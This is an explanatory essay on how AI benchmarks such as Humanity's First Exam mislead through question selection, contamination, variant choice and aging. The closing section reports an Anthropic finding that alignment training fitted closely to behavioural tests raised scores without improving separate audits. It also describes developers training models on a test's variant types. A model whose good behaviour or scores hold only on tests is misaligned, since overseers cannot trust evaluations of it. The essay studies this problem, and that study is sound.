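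The best models' error rates of 2% to 4% should therefore not be used to forecast their performance on ordinary work. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with such an error rate could fail most multi-step tasks, because small errors compound. If errors were independent, a model with 96% accuracy per step would fail more than half of tasks at around 17 steps, and one with 98% accuracy at around 35. But those accuracies come from questions chosen because they tend to cause mistakes, and the best models probably make fewer on ordinary easy questions. On the other hand, Kelly and colleagues tested only single prompts without tools, and an agent working through a long job can go wrong in ways these prompts don't test.

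Selection also affects comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each fail 50 out of 1,000 questions, including 20 that both fail. If a tester keeps only the 50 that A failed, A will score 0% and B will score 60%, although they are equally accurate on the full set.

Humanity's First Exam has a milder form of this bias. Five models did the screening, and one mistake in 20 answers was enough for a task to stay in. The five are still at a disadvantage against models that did not take part, because a task that only an outside model would fail could not get in. Newer models from the same companies may share the disadvantage if they have the same weaknesses. Two of the screening models came from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI, so tasks that only OpenAI's models fail had fewer chances to be included. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had the two highest accuracies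 on a single try. The screening may have helped them, or they may simply be better at these tasks. DeepMind could check by recording which models failed each base task during screening, then seeing whether the ranking changes without the tasks that only one company's models failed.

Luck also affects which questions pass the screening. If each of the five models gets a question right 98% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 answers is 33%. About a third of such questions would therefore pass, although no model has any particular trouble with them. On a second attempt, the same five models would do better on these questions without having improved. A newer model's high score is therefore evidence of progress only if the older models also take the finished test, with fresh answers.

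Humanity's Last Exam, an earlier benchmark of expert-level questions, had a much stricter rule. According to Texas A&M University (2026), its makers removed any question that one of the tested models could answer. The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"* reports that 13,000 of the 70,000 candidate questions were too difficult for the models and went on to human reviewers. At least one model had therefore answered about four out of five candidates, while the leading models failed about 90% of the finished exam. That failure rate describes how models did on the questions left after filtering, not on all the questions that experts had submitted.

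### How the mix of questions affects the total

Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. The largest groups are misjudged positions, directions or paths in an image (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts (58%), so the error rate was at least about twice as high on prompts with images as on those with text alone. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with vision than with text. If the 73% figure pools the answers of all 18 models, it mostly reflects the weaker models, which made the most mistakes, and the share may differ for the best ones.

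The total therefore mainly measures how reliably models interpret images. Someone choosing a model to read contracts would learn more from the 57 text-only families, but that is a small sample. A family score of 92% on 57 families has a 95% margin of error of roughly plus or minus 7 points. For all 136 families, the margin is between 4 and 5 points, so even on the full test, models a few points apart could easily swap ranks.

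The categories are also weighted very unequally, with 13 families on following constraints, eight on manipulating symbols by rule, three on arithmetic and two on cause and effect. The researchers originally listed analogical reasoning among 23 abilities, but no family in the final set tests it. These proportions depend partly on where the researchers found failures and do not represent how often people need each ability.

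The categories also don't fully separate one ability from another. Kelly and colleagues required every base task to test a single ability, so that the cause of a failure would be clear. They classify the neon sign task as a test of identifying colours, but the model also has to read five words, find the third letter in each, keep the colours in order and put semicolons between them. This is closer to a composition, and a wrong answer could come from any of these steps.

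In tests with paraphrases alone, the ranking can still depend on which kinds of rewording the evaluator includes. Thomas and Thomas found that none of the nine models in FormInv was the best on all eight of their kinds. They conclude that anyone who chooses the kinds for a benchmark is also choosing how much weight each model's strengths will have. Claude Sonnet did worse than GPT-4o on changes in order, but when the rewording replaced a term with its definition, Claude failed about 6% of the time and GPT-4o 10%. A test that combined the two would produce these failure rates:

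| Share of changes in order | Share of unpacked definitions | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 6% | 10% | Claude Sonnet |
| 10% | 90% | 7% | 9% | Claude Sonnet |
| 50% | 50% | 11% | 5% | GPT-4o |
| 100% | 0% | 17% | 0% | GPT-4o |

The lead switches when about 19% of the items are changes in order. A benchmark's designer could easily include a larger or smaller share without thinking about it.

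These rates are based on so few items that chance may explain both the two models' opposite weaknesses and the finding that no model led on all eight kinds. Even a model that was truly the best on every kind, with an 80% chance of coming first on each, would lead on all of them only 17% of the time. But the same arithmetic applies to any models whose weaknesses do differ, and evaluators can seldom rule out such differences in advance.

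Difficulty can change the ranking in the same way. On a set of 100 harder theorems, Thomas and Thomas found that all eight kinds of rewording had similar failure rates, between 28% and 35%, so it mattered less which kinds a test included. But the two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, were now the most consistent.

Evaluators can deal with this by reporting a score for each kind of variant and letting readers apply their own weights. Thomas and Thomas supply a tool that does the weighting. The user specifies which kinds of rewording are likely to come up, and the tool recommends the model with the lowest expected failure rate on them. The recommendation is only as reliable as the individual failure rates, and measuring those takes many more items than measuring an overall score.

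### How tests age

Variants are meant to expose contamination, but once they are public, models can memorize them as easily as the original questions. Developers can also train a model on a type of variant without using the published items. For example, if a test involves counting mugs in pictures, a developer can produce thousands of similar pictures, and the model may learn to count mugs reliably without getting better at counting people in a crowd.

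Training of this kind often improves performance on new items of the same type, but the improvement can be narrow. Xie and colleagues trained models on knight-and-knave puzzles, and the models failed almost all the puzzles that swapped the two roles. The safety classifiers that Pinneri and Louizos trained on paraphrases were not reliably more consistent in unfamiliar styles.

Readers cannot tell from rising scores alone which kind of improvement has taken place. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) reports that scores on that exam rose within about a year of its publication in early 2025. By January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 38.3% and GPT-5 25.3%. The article attributes the rise to models getting better at the kinds of questions in the exam. That is possible, but models would also have scored higher if they had become more knowledgeable. The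 exam's makers had also removed every question that a model could answer, so scores started near the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall. Separating these explanations would require new expert questions, written after the models' training had ended and not screened against any model.

### Three ways to keep a test useful

Evaluators can keep items private, generate new ones for each test or invent new types of variant. Each remedy deals with a different part of the problem:

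| Remedy | What it prevents | What it does not prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private items | Memorizing the items | Training on similar items | Outsiders cannot look for faults |
| Generated items | Memorizing the items | Training on items from a similar generator | Each batch needs checking for meaning and difficulty |
| New variant types | Passing because of training on the old types | Training on the new type after it becomes known | Scores from different versions are not comparable |

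DeepMind has published 112 of the 544 prompts and kept the other 432 private. Comparing a model's scores on the two sets is a simple check for memorization, because a model that has memorized the public prompts should do better on them. But there are only 28 public families, so if a model's family score is around 90%, a difference of less than about 12 points between the public and private families could be due to chance. Comparing accuracy on single prompts would be somewhat more sensitive.

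Secrecy makes errors harder to find. Outsiders could correct MMLU's answer key and remove MathCheck's faulty paraphrases because they could read the items. Most of Humanity's First Exam is private, so they have to rely on DeepMind, whose own models are in the ranking. OpenAI's models came out ahead of Google's, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. Private items can also leak during testing, because a model that runs on its developer's computers receives every prompt there. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in proprietary benchmarks. In principle, such an environment can hide the items from the model's developer and the model from the test's owner, but it would not let a third party check whether the answers are right.

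**Generated items.** A program can produce new questions for every test, so there is no fixed set to memorize or keep secret. The work goes into writing the program, and a flaw in it, such as the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic's templates, affects the whole test. Checking takes little effort when a program can calculate the answers, as Bao and colleagues' solver did for their logic puzzles, but few everyday tasks are formal enough for this. A language model can write a much wider range of items, but someone has to check them and may have to discard most, as happened with the supposedly irrelevant remarks that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for arithmetic problems.

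A developer who knows how a generator works can build a similar one for training. The scores then show only that the model has learned what the generator produces. To test for more, evaluators have to change the generator in a way the developer did not expect.

**New variant types.** This remedy gives the best evidence that an ability extends beyond earlier tests, but it takes the most human effort. Even for Humanity's First Exam, where the researchers already knew what kinds of task they wanted, only 136 of the 321 base tasks that met their criteria became families in the final set. DeepMind is now looking for more through a public competition that runs until 15 December 2026. Rojas reports that it offers $50,000 worth of merchandise from Kaggle, which hosts the benchmark, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

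These questions will again be chosen because models fail them. If every new version contains only questions that the latest models fail, scores will start low each time, even if models are failing fewer easy questions than before. Evaluators can allow for this by keeping some old questions in every version and testing older models on the new ones. They could also include a random sample of everyday questions that nobody has screened against a model. The sample would have to be large, because most models would get nearly all of these questions right, but only this part of the test could be used to estimate how common such failures are.

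### When training stays close to the test

Even a private, freshly written variant is a weak check if it closely resembles what the model has practised. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic describe this problem in alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave well in general. They report that training a model directly on cases like those in a behavioural test raised its score on that test but did not improve its results in separate audits.

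If the researchers had checked the training only with reworded versions of the test cases, they would probably have concluded that it worked. The wording would have been new to the model, but the situations would have been much the same as in training. The audits differed enough from the training to show that the improvement was narrow, but not exactly how far it extended. Finding that out would take a series of tests increasingly different from the training cases: the same cases reworded, new cases with the same kind of dilemma, different dilemmas, and finally ordinary work in which nothing suggests a test.

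The same reasoning applies to arithmetic or counting. A model that passes every paraphrase of the books problem has shown that it can handle rewording in similar problems. To support a claim about measuring things in general, evaluators need tasks unlike both the training data and the earlier variants. They also have to keep the results out of the training process, because a test stops being distant from the training data once developers use it to decide what to train on next.
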